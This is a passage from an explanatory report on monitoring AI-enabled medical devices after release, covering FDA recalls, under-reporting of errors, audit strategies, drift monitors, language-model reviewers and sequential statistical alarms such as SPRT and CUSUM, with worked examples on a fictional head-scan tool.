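Recalls are a second source of evidence. A recall can mean anything from a software update to taking a product off the market, and the maker normally starts it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused another 44.

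Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share that an earlier study found for all 510(k) devices. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. Risk was still highest early on in the paper's survival analysis, which adjusts for this. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that.

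Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as an event, so one software fault shared by several products would count several times. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it was "not able to confirm" the study's figures.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly, as the authors suggest, but large companies also tend to sell more units and more hardware, and the analysis did not adjust for either.

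A newer study suggests that hardware matters a lot. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices to August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43 of them:

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
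| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |

Devices that lacked a clinical study were three times as likely to have a recall before adjustment, but most of that difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for hardware and other features. For a typical device with both software and hardware, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely. The hazard ratio for missing information was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The statistical method shrinks weak effects, so the true difference could be larger. Still, missing validation looks like a modest risk factor at most, and much less important than whether the software comes with hardware.

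None of this gives an error rate. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) illustrates what a recall record contains. TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In September 2023 its maker warned that one software version displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The record identifies the version, the number of units (141), the possible injuries and the cause, a software design change. It does not give the number of operations, how often the display was wrong or whether anyone was hurt, and it does not mention AI.

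If a bad update reached all 200 hospitals that use the fictional head-scan tool, the recall record might list 200 installations whether the fault had harmed one patient or a hundred. If the tool kept missing 2,700 bleeds a year, as its labelled sensitivity implies, there would probably be no recall, because the tool would be meeting its specification. Some faults also disappear through updates that the maker doesn't label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count those. Sebin and Sebin cite a 2026 study in which 45% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions.

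Recalls show how much the reports miss. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for all 903 devices, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some makers may have found the fault in their own tests before it affected a patient, and some reports may exist under a name the search did not match. Either way, anyone who relied on these sources would have had no warning about those 22 devices.

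### Alleged injuries and the makers' replies

TruDi is also the main case in the Reuters investigation. The device had been on sale for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where the system allegedly misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery have sued, and one alleges that the company accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

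Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link with the AI. Reuters could not verify the claims, partly because a court order restricts access to the supporting documents.

Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, which is a good reason to investigate but not proof. Sales may have grown, and nobody has published the number of operations. The lawsuits and the 2023 recall letter, which asked customers to report problems, could also have prompted reports. The recall does confirm that TruDi's software once showed an instrument in the wrong place. But the recall concerned a curette, and both strokes followed procedures in which surgeons widen the sinus with a balloon. To settle the question, investigators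 would need the system's logs from the operations and confirmation of whether the AI features were in use.

Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that no patient was harmed. It blamed some of the others on how the data were displayed, but declined to explain every case in full. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyzes prenatal ultrasound images, was mislabelling fetal structures. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue".

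Only the companies had the data to check their conclusions, which could all be right. In the Medtronic case, outsiders have to take 15 of the 16 conclusions on trust.

### Is harm rare, or does nobody report it?

In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health lists 244 stand-alone AI devices in ten product codes with no reports or recalls, including 83 triage products. Babic and colleagues' table shows two triage reports, so the total is not quite zero, but it is remarkably low. Hardian Health considers three explanations: nobody uses the products, they are perfectly safe, or nobody reports their errors. It favors the third.

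Perfect safety can be ruled out as far as errors are concerned, because head-scan tools do miss bleeds. Such misses are almost entirely absent from MAUDE, though this may be lawful if makers regard them as within specification. Whether *harm* is missing too is harder to judge, because the number of reports depends on three unknowns:

reports = uses × harmful errors per use × reporting rate

Suppose, for illustration, that American triage tools had read 10,000,000 scans by the end of 2023. Two reports would then fit a harmful error in 1 of every 300,000 scans with 6% of them reported, which would mean 33 harmed patients. They would fit equally well with the fictional tool's rate of 1 harmful error in every 10,000 scans and 0.2% of them reported, which would mean 1,000 harmed patients.

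There is some evidence that clinicians stop most errors before they do harm. In the 18-hospital comparison, radiologists had reported every known bleed that the tool missed. Sebin and Sebin describe a language-model assistant used in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse event that the investigators attributed to the assistant. This is encouraging but does not rule out rare harm. If half the patients were in the assistant's group, the rule of three would exclude only rates of such events above about 1 in 1,600.

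There is more direct evidence that errors go unreported. The FDA once warned health care providers about software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain, because it had evidence that some providers did not understand the software's intended use and might misdiagnose patients. The 2023 analysis searched for reports on such tools and found none. Makers that look for errors also find them. HeartFlow regularly reviews its own results, according to Hardian Health, and its product code has 137 reports, some of them on possible false negatives. The maker of RayStation, which plans radiotherapy, reported minor problems more than 90 times. These two companies are unlikely to be the only ones whose products have errors worth reporting.

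So the low counts are very little help in judging safety. Reporting clearly misses most errors and probably a good deal of harm, but how much harm is unknown. Sebin and Sebin point out that no one has estimated AI-related harm relative to how often people use the tools.

Even with better reports, researchers would need two more things to work out how often these tools harm patients: the number of scans, which makers could supply from their servers, and a count of harm that does not depend on anyone reporting it. They could take 300,000 scans from hospitals that use a tool like the fictional one. At its labelled sensitivity, the tool would miss about 810 bleeds, most of which researchers could find by comparing its output with the radiologists' reports. They would then need to follow only those patients, although this would overlook any harm from false alarms. They should find about one injured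 patient if harm is as rare as 1 in 300,000 scans, and about 30 if it is 1 in 10,000. If they found 30 and none of those cases were in MAUDE, the reporting rate would almost certainly be below 10%.

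## How can errors be found without waiting for a report?

Researchers can find a tool's errors by comparing its output with what later happened to the patients. This kind of comparison revealed the weakness of a sepsis warning model from Epic, which sells record software to many American hospitals. Hundreds of them were using the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a check of its scores against 38,455 hospital stays at their own center.

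Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

Outside researchers exposed the problem. Staff reports probably never would have, because a patient who develops sepsis without an alert looks like any other patient with sepsis, and a nurse who dismisses a false alert has no injury to report.

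### Comparing outputs with later diagnoses

Hospitals can find errors by comparing the AI's outputs with patients' later records. This requires a stored copy of every output, a link to those records and an agreed definition of the condition. The comparison catches errors that nobody noticed at the time, including those of risk scores, which can't be judged one patient at a time. It misses patients who go to another hospital or die at home. It can also misclassify a success as an error. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record.

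The choice of measure also matters, because a model can rank patients fairly well and still produce alerts that staff learn to ignore. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC exceeded the usual standard, but when an oversight committee asked how many of the patients it flagged as high-risk had returned, it learned that fewer than half had.

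### Disagreement between the tool and the clinician

Many monitoring programs look for cases where the tool and the radiologist's report disagree, because a report on a head scan is usually ready within hours, while outcomes can take months to appear. *Real World Performance Evaluation* (2025), a study of one bleed detector in routine use, found that the detector performed worse than the 93.6% sensitivity and 92.3% specificity in its FDA clearance. The detector was more likely to miss small or old bleeds.

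Someone has to classify each report as showing a bleed or not. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, used nine language models to do this from the conclusions of reports on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, including all those where the models' consensus disagreed with the bleed detector. In 236 of the reviewed reports (14%), the wording was too vague or incomplete to tell whether the patient had a bleed. The language models also often counted swelling or bruising of the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, because their instructions had not ruled it out. A hospital that relied on those counts would wrongly conclude that the detector had missed bleeds.

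A bigger weakness is that the radiologists in this study could see the detector's results before they wrote their reports. If a wrong result persuades a radiologist, the report will agree with it, and comparing the two won't reveal the error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A low rate of disagreement can therefore mean either that the tool is accurate or that its users have stopped checking it.

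The example audit in the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance partly avoids this. The hospital is testing a tool that detects pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. It first runs the tool in "shadow mode", with the results hidden from clinicians, and compares them with reports that the tool cannot have influenced. It repeats the audit once the tool is live. In the guidance's example, disagreement rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, so the hospital reviews the affected cases and monitors the tool more closely.

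The type of disagreement a hospital checks also determines whose errors it finds. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a program that covered 111,674 urgent CT scans over two and a half years. It emailed the quality team whenever the AI had flagged a bleed, a broken neck or a clot in the lung, but the radiologist had reported none and had not opened the AI's result. This happened 46 times, and in 26 of those cases the radiologist had missed a real finding. Catching these errors helped the patients, but all 26 were human errors. To find bleeds the AI missed, a hospital has to search for scans where the radiologist reported a bleed and the AI did not flag one.

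Disagreement can also help find errors in tools that write text. At Stanford Health Care, a language model reads a patient's notes and recommends whether to refer the patient to a specialist, and a clinician accepts or rejects the recommendation. The hospital tracks how often clinicians disagree and investigates if the rate rises (Keyes, *Trust but verify*, 2025).

### What would 2,000 chart reviews find?

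Suppose reviewers have time to check 2,000 of the fictional head-scan tool's 1,000,000 scans. If they choose at random, they will find 0.2 harmful errors on average, and about 82% of such audits will find none.

Suppose the tool and the radiologist disagree on 2% of scans, or 20,000 a year, and that these contain 80 of the 100 harmful errors. One in 250 of these scans involves a harmful error, so reviewing 2,000 of them would find about 8, forty times as many as reviewing 2,000 scans chosen at random.

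The 2% discordance rate is optimistic, because at the specificities that head-scan tools have achieved in use, false alarms alone would affect 4% to 10% of bleed-free scans. If 6% of scans were discordant and contained the same 80 harmful errors, reviewing 2,000 of the discordant scans would find fewer than 3.

Reviewers can find many more of the harmful errors by leaving out the false alarms. Of the 20,000 discordant scans, only 2,700 are bleeds that the tool missed and the radiologist reported. If all 80 harmful errors are among them, reviewers who check 2,000 of these scans will find about 59. Each of the 200 hospitals would have 13 or 14 such scans a year, so one radiologist could check them all and find out whether the delay hurt anyone. But this audit would miss any patient harmed by a false alarm.

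Random audit finds few errors for the number of scans reviewed, but it is still useful because it can find kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. It is also the only one of these audits that estimates the error rate across all scans.

### When the tool and the radiologist are both wrong

The other 20 harmful errors are among the 980,000 scans on which the tool and the radiologist agree. That is 1 in 49,000, so randomly reviewing 2,000 of these scans would find 0.04 errors on average. Most discordance programs don't review these scans at all. The Royal College of Radiologists' example audit counts a case as a true negative when the AI and the report agree that nothing is wrong. If both have missed a collapsed lung, the audit counts the case as correct, which slightly raises the tool's measured specificity and leaves the miss out of its measured sensitivity.

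The 20% is an assumption, and an audit of this size could not check it. If reviewers read 2,000 of the agreed scans and found no harmful errors, then by the rule of three they could exclude only rates above 1 in 667. The agreed group could still contain almost 1,500 harmful errors a year, far more than the 80 in the discordant group.

A second AI can catch some of these errors. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to check a commercial bleed detector on 2,919 scans. The detector was wrong on 592 of them, and on 138 of those (23%) all five models gave the same wrong answer. Most of these 138 scans showed either a very faint bleed or features that closely resembled one. Radiologists also find such scans hard, so they and the software often misread the same patients' scans.

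The extra checking also produces false alarms. When only 5% of scans showed a bleed, as in the fictional tool's hospitals, warnings about scans the detector had called clear had a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and improved accuracy by only 0.41%.

Following patients over time is a better way to find the worst of these errors, because a missed bleed that seriously harms a patient usually leads to another diagnosis. Suppose that each year 2,000 patients return within 30 days and are found to have a bleed, after both the tool and the radiologist called their first scan clear. Suppose also that 15 of the 20 hidden harmful errors are among these cases. Most of the 2,000 patients will have fallen again or started to bleed after the first scan. A reviewer who rereads the first scans without knowing what the tool or the radiologist concluded can identify those where the bleed was already visible.

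| Which 2,000 scans reviewers check | Harmful errors found, on average |
|---|---|
| Any scans, at random | 0.2 |
| Scans on which the tool and the report disagree | 8 |
| Bleeds in the report that the tool did not flag | 59 |
| Scans that both called clear, at random | 0.04 |
| Scans that both called clear, where a bleed was diagnosed within 30 days | 15 |

### Trigger tools

Searching for patients who return with a bleed is a simple trigger tool, the kind of checklist the inspector general's reviewers used to find harm in hospital records. Other triggers for event (a) could be emergency brain surgery, an unplanned move to intensive care or a late correction to a radiology report. Hospitals used trigger tools long before clinical AI. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues compared ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three American hospitals. A trigger tool found 354 of the 393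 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4.

A hospital could find the allergic reaction in event (b) by searching for patients who needed epinephrine soon after receiving a new antibiotic. The tenfold dose in event (c) did no harm, but it would appear in the pharmacy's log of corrected prescriptions.

A trigger identifies an injured patient but does not show whether software was involved, so reviewers would also need to know which AI tools were used in that patient's care and what each produced. In event (b), they would need the scribe's note and a recording or transcript of the consultation, if anyone kept one. Triggers also miss injuries that do not lead to a distinctive treatment, such as a slow decline after a late diagnosis.

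### Why drift monitors miss rare errors

Unlike the methods above, drift monitors don't need anyone to establish what was really wrong with the patient. They compare the tool's recent inputs or outputs with those from a baseline period and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. An input monitor might track patients' ages, scanner models or image brightness, while an output monitor might track the share of scans that the tool flags.

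*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) recommends watching both. One of its examples follows a single scanner, using a measure of divergence that is zero when two sets of outputs have the same distribution. The scanner's software changed in week 6, and the divergence crossed the alarm threshold in week 7. The hospital paused the triage tool while staff fixed how the tool prepared images, and the divergence was back to normal by week 10. Complaints would probably have taken longer to reveal the fault.

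Drift monitors work well for a fault like this because it affects many scans at once, but rare errors hardly change the totals. The fictional tool flags about 68,600 scans a year (51,300 real bleeds and 17,300 false alarms). If an update made it miss another 900 bleeds a year, all with serious consequences, harmful errors would rise from 100 to 1,000 a year, but the share of scans flagged would fall only from 6.9% to 6.8%. A hospital with 5,000 scans a year would expect 338 or 339 flags instead of 343, and chance alone moves that number by about 18. An input monitor would detect no change because the scans would be the same as before.

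A steady error rate is even harder to detect this way. If the tool has made 100 harmful errors a year since hospitals installed it, a monitor that only tracks change will not flag them.

The monitors can raise false alarms just as easily. If a hospital becomes a trauma center and the share of its scans with a bleed rises from 5.4% to 8%, the tool will flag about 9.3% of scans instead of 6.9%. Both monitors may well raise an alarm, although the tool is as accurate as before. A higher alarm threshold would prevent this but delay the detection of real faults.

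Rotalinti and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift, which helps explain both failures. In covariate drift, the inputs change, as with a new scanner. In target drift, the condition becomes more or less common, or hospitals begin to label it differently. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same inputs changes, for example because doctors have revised the criteria for a disease. Only concept drift necessarily makes the tool's old answers wrong, and a monitor that checks only inputs can't detect it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore want separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for losses of accuracy, as they argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. The second kind of test needs some confirmed diagnoses, so a hospital can use a drift monitor to decide when to audit, but it still has to do the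 audit.

### Rerunning fixed test cases

A hospital can also keep a set of cases with known answers and retest the software on them whenever it changes. Stanford does this for language models, whose makers update and withdraw them on their own schedule. In Keyes's example, clinicians say whether they would refer each of 100 patients to a specialist, and the hospital compares every new model's answers with theirs. The data never leave the hospital, so no model can have seen the answers in training.

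Reruns are a good way to detect that an update has changed the software's output. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to software that measures lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. Staff compared the two versions' results on the same scans and found different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change their follow-up.

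The old and new versions have to be compared case by case. Suppose the head-scan tool's test set contains 500 bleeds, and each version misses 25. Both have a sensitivity of 95%, but the new version might miss 10 bleeds that the old one found. If those 10 are all near the base of the skull, the update has created a new fault that doesn't show in the overall sensitivity.

A fixed test set also can't reveal a problem that affects only new images. If a hospital had stored hundreds of mammograms before the software update that tripled recalls, rerunning the AI on them afterwards would have given the same results, because the old software had produced those images. The hospital would have needed new mammograms to detect the problem. Staff noticed anyway because the AI was flagging nearly half of all women, but a subtler change might have gone unnoticed for months.

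Rare harmful errors are also hard to find, because a random set of 1,000 scans will probably not contain one that causes them. Hospitals can add the scan from each serious miss they confirm. Testing the AI on the set will then show whether an old fault has returned, but not whether a new one has appeared.

### Can language models review what other models write?

Nearly one-third of American hospitals have built generative AI into their record systems, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). One company's AI scribe drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. At five minutes a note, people would need over 80,000 hours to check one week's output, so developers and hospitals have started using language models as reviewers.

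Stanford checks the output of its record assistant, which more than 4,000 clinicians have used, for invented statements. Software splits each output into separate claims, such as "the patient has a headache", and a language model checks every claim against the patient's notes. Keyes says that one monthly analysis found a much higher rate of unsupported claims from an older model than from two others, and that this led to a recommendation to stop using the older model.

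This procedure starts from what the output contains, so it cannot find omissions such as the missing allergy in event (b). Language models are poor at spotting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight reviewer designs did little better than chance at distinguishing a complete note from the same note with one fact removed. Instructing the reviewer to check for completeness did not solve the problem. Having it look in the note for each fact from the transcript improved results, but only partly.

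Language models used as reviewers can also approve dangerous advice. In an evaluation of a tool that advises on the care of children, models asked to grade answers as pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe. For the tenfold dose in event (c), an ordinary program that compares the dose with a permitted range would be a safer check than a second language model.

High agreement with clinicians can hide such failures. If 1 note in 1,000 omits an allergy, a reviewer that passes every note will agree with a careful clinician 99.9% of the time and find none of the omissions. The results also depend heavily on the wording of the reviewer's instructions. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only those instructions raised the share of suspected errors the reviewer confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that edits the instructions mid-year therefore can't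 compare error rates from before and after the change.

Using several models is supposed to reduce these problems, and the FDA is funding a large test of the idea, which has no results yet. It awarded Cognita Imaging, part of the Radiology Partners group, $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that grades radiology reports written by humans and by AI. According to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026), the 18-month contract began on June 22, 2026, and will cover about a million exams, while studies with human readers usually cover a few hundred. Radiologists will examine the cases with the largest disagreements.

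The size of the test should help with rare findings and unusual scanners. But a jury of models is useful only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. In the evaluation of the children's care tool, panels of models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single model did, and the models agreed with one another more than with the physicians. If radiologists review only the cases on which the models disagree, they will miss the errors that all the models share. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of the cases on which all the models agreed, without seeing the jury's verdict. They also warn that a developer who keeps choosing the version of a scribe with the highest scores may end up with one whose errors the reviewer can't detect.

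### How many hospitals do this, and what does it cost?

In a 2023 survey that Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed, 61% of American hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, but continuous monitoring seems much less common. IHI says most organizations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and most health systems lack the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) says that most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring. Manufacturers rarely plan for monitoring either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release.

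Stanford is one of the exceptions. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes its framework for checking whether each system is running properly, is still accurate and still benefits patients and clinicians. Every monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. The last two are easy to neglect. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urges buyers to decide who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management.

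Smaller hospitals could share the work through a registry. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs one that collects details of scanners, imaging protocols and software versions, and tracks how often AI results match radiologists' reports. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain that each site can compare its results with national figures and similar facilities. A small hospital could then find out that its tool misses more than others do, but the comparison would not reveal an error that the tool makes everywhere. The registry opened in late 2024, and Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were joining.

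Clinicians' time is the main expense. Keyes, when asked about the hourly cost of having clinicians label data, said it was higher than whatever number the audience had in mind. Stanford gets some of this labor from its users, who record whether they agree with the software as part of their normal work. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. The figure was hypothetical, but the question is fair because a hospital has to pay for both the tool and the people who check it.

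For the fictional head-scan tool, suppose a review takes ten minutes and a radiologist's time costs $200 an hour. Checking 2,000 scans then costs about $67,000. At that rate, a random audit costs $333,000 for each harmful error it finds. The cost per harmful error falls to $8,300 if reviewers look only at discordant scans, and to $1,100 if they look only at bleeds the tool missed. Finding out what happened to the patients would cost extra. A hospital could check all 100 of its discordant scans in about 17 hours a year, so cost is a weak reason not to review them, at least for image-reading tools.

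The same hospital would find on average 0.4 harmful errors a year, or two every five years. It might reasonably decide not to repeat the work, and if all 200 hospitals did the same, nobody would find the other 80.

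## How much data does it take to confirm a rare error, and when should an alarm sound?

Suppose an update triples the fictional head-scan tool's harmful errors, from 100 a year to 300. Someone who counts errors every month has to decide what count should trigger an alarm. If the alarm sounds too easily, reviewers will waste time on false alarms and may start to ignore it. But each month of delay means about 17 more injured patients than before the update.

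### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A single significance test at the usual 5% level has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm if the tool hasn't changed, but repeating the test raises that chance. An analyst who tests each month's count separately has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 71% in two years. Testing the running total slows the increase because each test shares most of its data with the one before, but the chance still reaches about 19% after ten tests and keeps rising.

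Sequential tests let analysts check the data as often as they like while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at a chosen level. Testing only once, on a date fixed in advance, would also limit false alarms, but patients would go on being injured until then.

### The sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s. After each new batch of data, the analyst calculates how much more probable the data are if the error rate has risen than if it hasn't. For counts of rare events, the logarithm of that ratio is

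LLR = c × ln R − (R − 1) × μ

where c is the number of events so far, μ is the number expected at the usual rate, and R is the increase being tested for. The analyst raises an alarm if the LLR reaches an upper limit, gives the all-clear if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise keeps collecting data. An upper limit of ln 20, or 3.0, keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5% at most. A lower limit of −ln 5, or −1.6, keeps the chance of missing a real increase of size R to 20% at most. If the observations are independent and identically distributed, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*.

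At a 6% reporting rate, the head-scan tool normally averages half an error report a month. Testing for a tripling means setting R to 3, so each report adds 1.1 to the LLR and each *expected* report subtracts 2. Four months after the update, μ is 2. Six reports by then would give an LLR of 2.6, just below the alarm threshold, and seven would give 3.7 and trigger an alarm.

The test's weakness is that the analyst has to choose R in advance. This caused a problem for the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US government project that searches the records of several large health plans for harm from vaccines. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the project's researchers tested the same data on a new childhood vaccine for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling. One test gave a signal and the other gave an all-clear.

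Suppose a vaccine raises a risk by 20%, so that 240 events occur where 200 were expected. With R set at 1.2, the LLR is 3.8, which triggers an alarm. With R set at 2, the LLR is −34, a strong all-clear, because 240 events are much closer to 200 than to the 400 expected if the risk had doubled.

### The maximized version

Martin Kulldorff, a statistician who worked on the project, solved this by letting the data choose R. His maximized test, MaxSPRT, uses whichever increase fits the data best, which is simply c ÷ μ. The formula becomes

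LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

when c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. Choosing the best-fitting R makes high values more likely by chance, so the limit has to be higher too. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) explains how to find it by simulation. A computer generates perhaps a million histories in which the product is harmless, records the highest LLR in each, and picks the limit that only 5% of them exceed.

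Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated the limits exactly. If surveillance of the head-scan tool were planned to last until 20 reports are expected, with no minimum number of events, a single report in the first 14 hours would be enough to signal. Requiring at least three reports prevents this, lowers the limit from 3.63 to 3.29, and lets the test detect most sizes of increase sooner. With that rule, the test would detect a tripling in the rate of reports after about five months on average, the time in which 2.5 reports would be expected at the baseline rate.

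That figure assumes that surveillance starts on the day of the update. If it started a year earlier and the tool behaved normally until the update, the normal months would dilute the bad ones, and the alarm would sound nearly ten months after the update.

### What happened when vaccine researchers used these tests

The Datalink researchers tried the SPRT on a rotavirus vaccine already known to cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) reports that the test detected the increased risk after 2,589 doses. This is quick, but the researchers knew which harm to look for, and a live program would also have had to wait for the records to arrive.

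Suling and Pigeot also describe a test of MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million members of American health plans. The method detected the known harms of four of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs chosen as harmless controls.

In live use, the Datalink produced ten signals in three years of weekly testing. One led to a change in national vaccine policy, and the other nine turned out not to be safety problems. Most of those nine came from data errors, confounding or changes in how clinics coded diagnoses. Sequential tests limit only the false alarms that arise by chance, so a hospital that uses one can expect to investigate many alarms with other causes.

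### The cumulative sum chart

An AI tool can be safe for two years and then become dangerous overnight because of an update. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, suits this better than MaxSPRT because it forgets the good months. Let m be the usual monthly count. To detect a rise from m to 3m, the analyst adds each month's count to a running sum, subtracts a fixed amount k, and never lets the sum fall below zero:

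new sum = max(0, old sum + this month's count − k), where k = 2m ÷ ln 3, or about 1.82m

The value of k is the difference between the two rates divided by the logarithm of their ratio, a general formula from *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*. Because k lies between m and 3m, the sum tends to stay near zero while the error rate is normal and to climb after it triples.

For national reports on the head-scan tool, m is 0.5 and k is 0.91. Here is one possible run, with the update at the start of month 4 and the alarm set at 4:

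| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Running sum | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 2.27 | 1.36 | 2.45 | 2.54 | 4.63 |

The alarm sounds in month 10, the seventh month of the fault. No single month looks alarming except perhaps the last.

With the alarm at 4, false alarms come on average no more than once in about 81 months. This follows from Gary Lorden's 1971 result that if a chart adds up log-likelihood ratios and the alarm is at ln γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ. The running sum here is the log-likelihood ratio divided by ln 3, so an alarm at 4 corresponds to 4 × ln 3, and γ is 3⁴, or 81. This is only an average, so a false alarm could still come in the first year.

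After the error rate triples, the sum rises by about 3m − k a month, so the alarm sounds after roughly 4 ÷ (3m − k) months, or 3.4 ÷ m months.

| What someone counts | Usual monthly count (m) | Count after the update | Approximate delay | Extra patients harmed nationwide by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every harmful error at one hospital | 0.04 | 0.125 | Nearly 7 years | 1,360 |
| National reports, at a 6% reporting rate | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 months | 110 |
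| Harmful errors in an audit of 2,000 discordant scans, spread over the year | 0.67 | 2 | 5 months | 85 |
| Harmful errors in a review of all discordant scans | 6.7 | 20 | Under a month | Fewer than 17 |

In the first three rows, the alarm sounds after about ten confirmed harmful errors, three or four of which would have happened without the update. About ten is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many errors it takes to confirm that the rate has tripled. The delay depends almost entirely on how long it takes to find them.

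### Where to set the alarm

The alarm level of 4 is a poor choice for a single hospital. When counts are this small, the true interval between false alarms is far longer than the guaranteed 81 months, probably more than a century. The hospital could instead investigate whenever it confirms two harmful errors within twelve months. This simpler rule would produce a false alarm about once in seven years and detect the tripling in about 18 months.

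But if all 200 hospitals used that rule, together they would raise about 28 false alarms a year. Pooling the data is better, because a shared review of all discordant scans would find the fault within a month and seldom raise a false alarm.

Anyone who watches many products has a similar problem. A regulator with one chart for each of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's AI list could get up to 240 false alarms a year if the alarm threshold were 4. Raising the threshold to 6 would cut that to at most 27, because each extra point triples the guaranteed interval between false alarms. The delay for national reports would grow only from 7 months to 10.

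A company with one product can set the alarm lower. It could start reading case files when the sum reaches 2, which might happen by chance as often as every nine months, and withdraw the update at 4 unless the files had revealed another explanation. With national reports, it would start reading after three or four months instead of seven. Kulldorff and Silva give a good reason to favor speed, which is that a delay after release affects everyone who uses the product, rather than only the people in a clinical trial.

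### Which assumptions matter most

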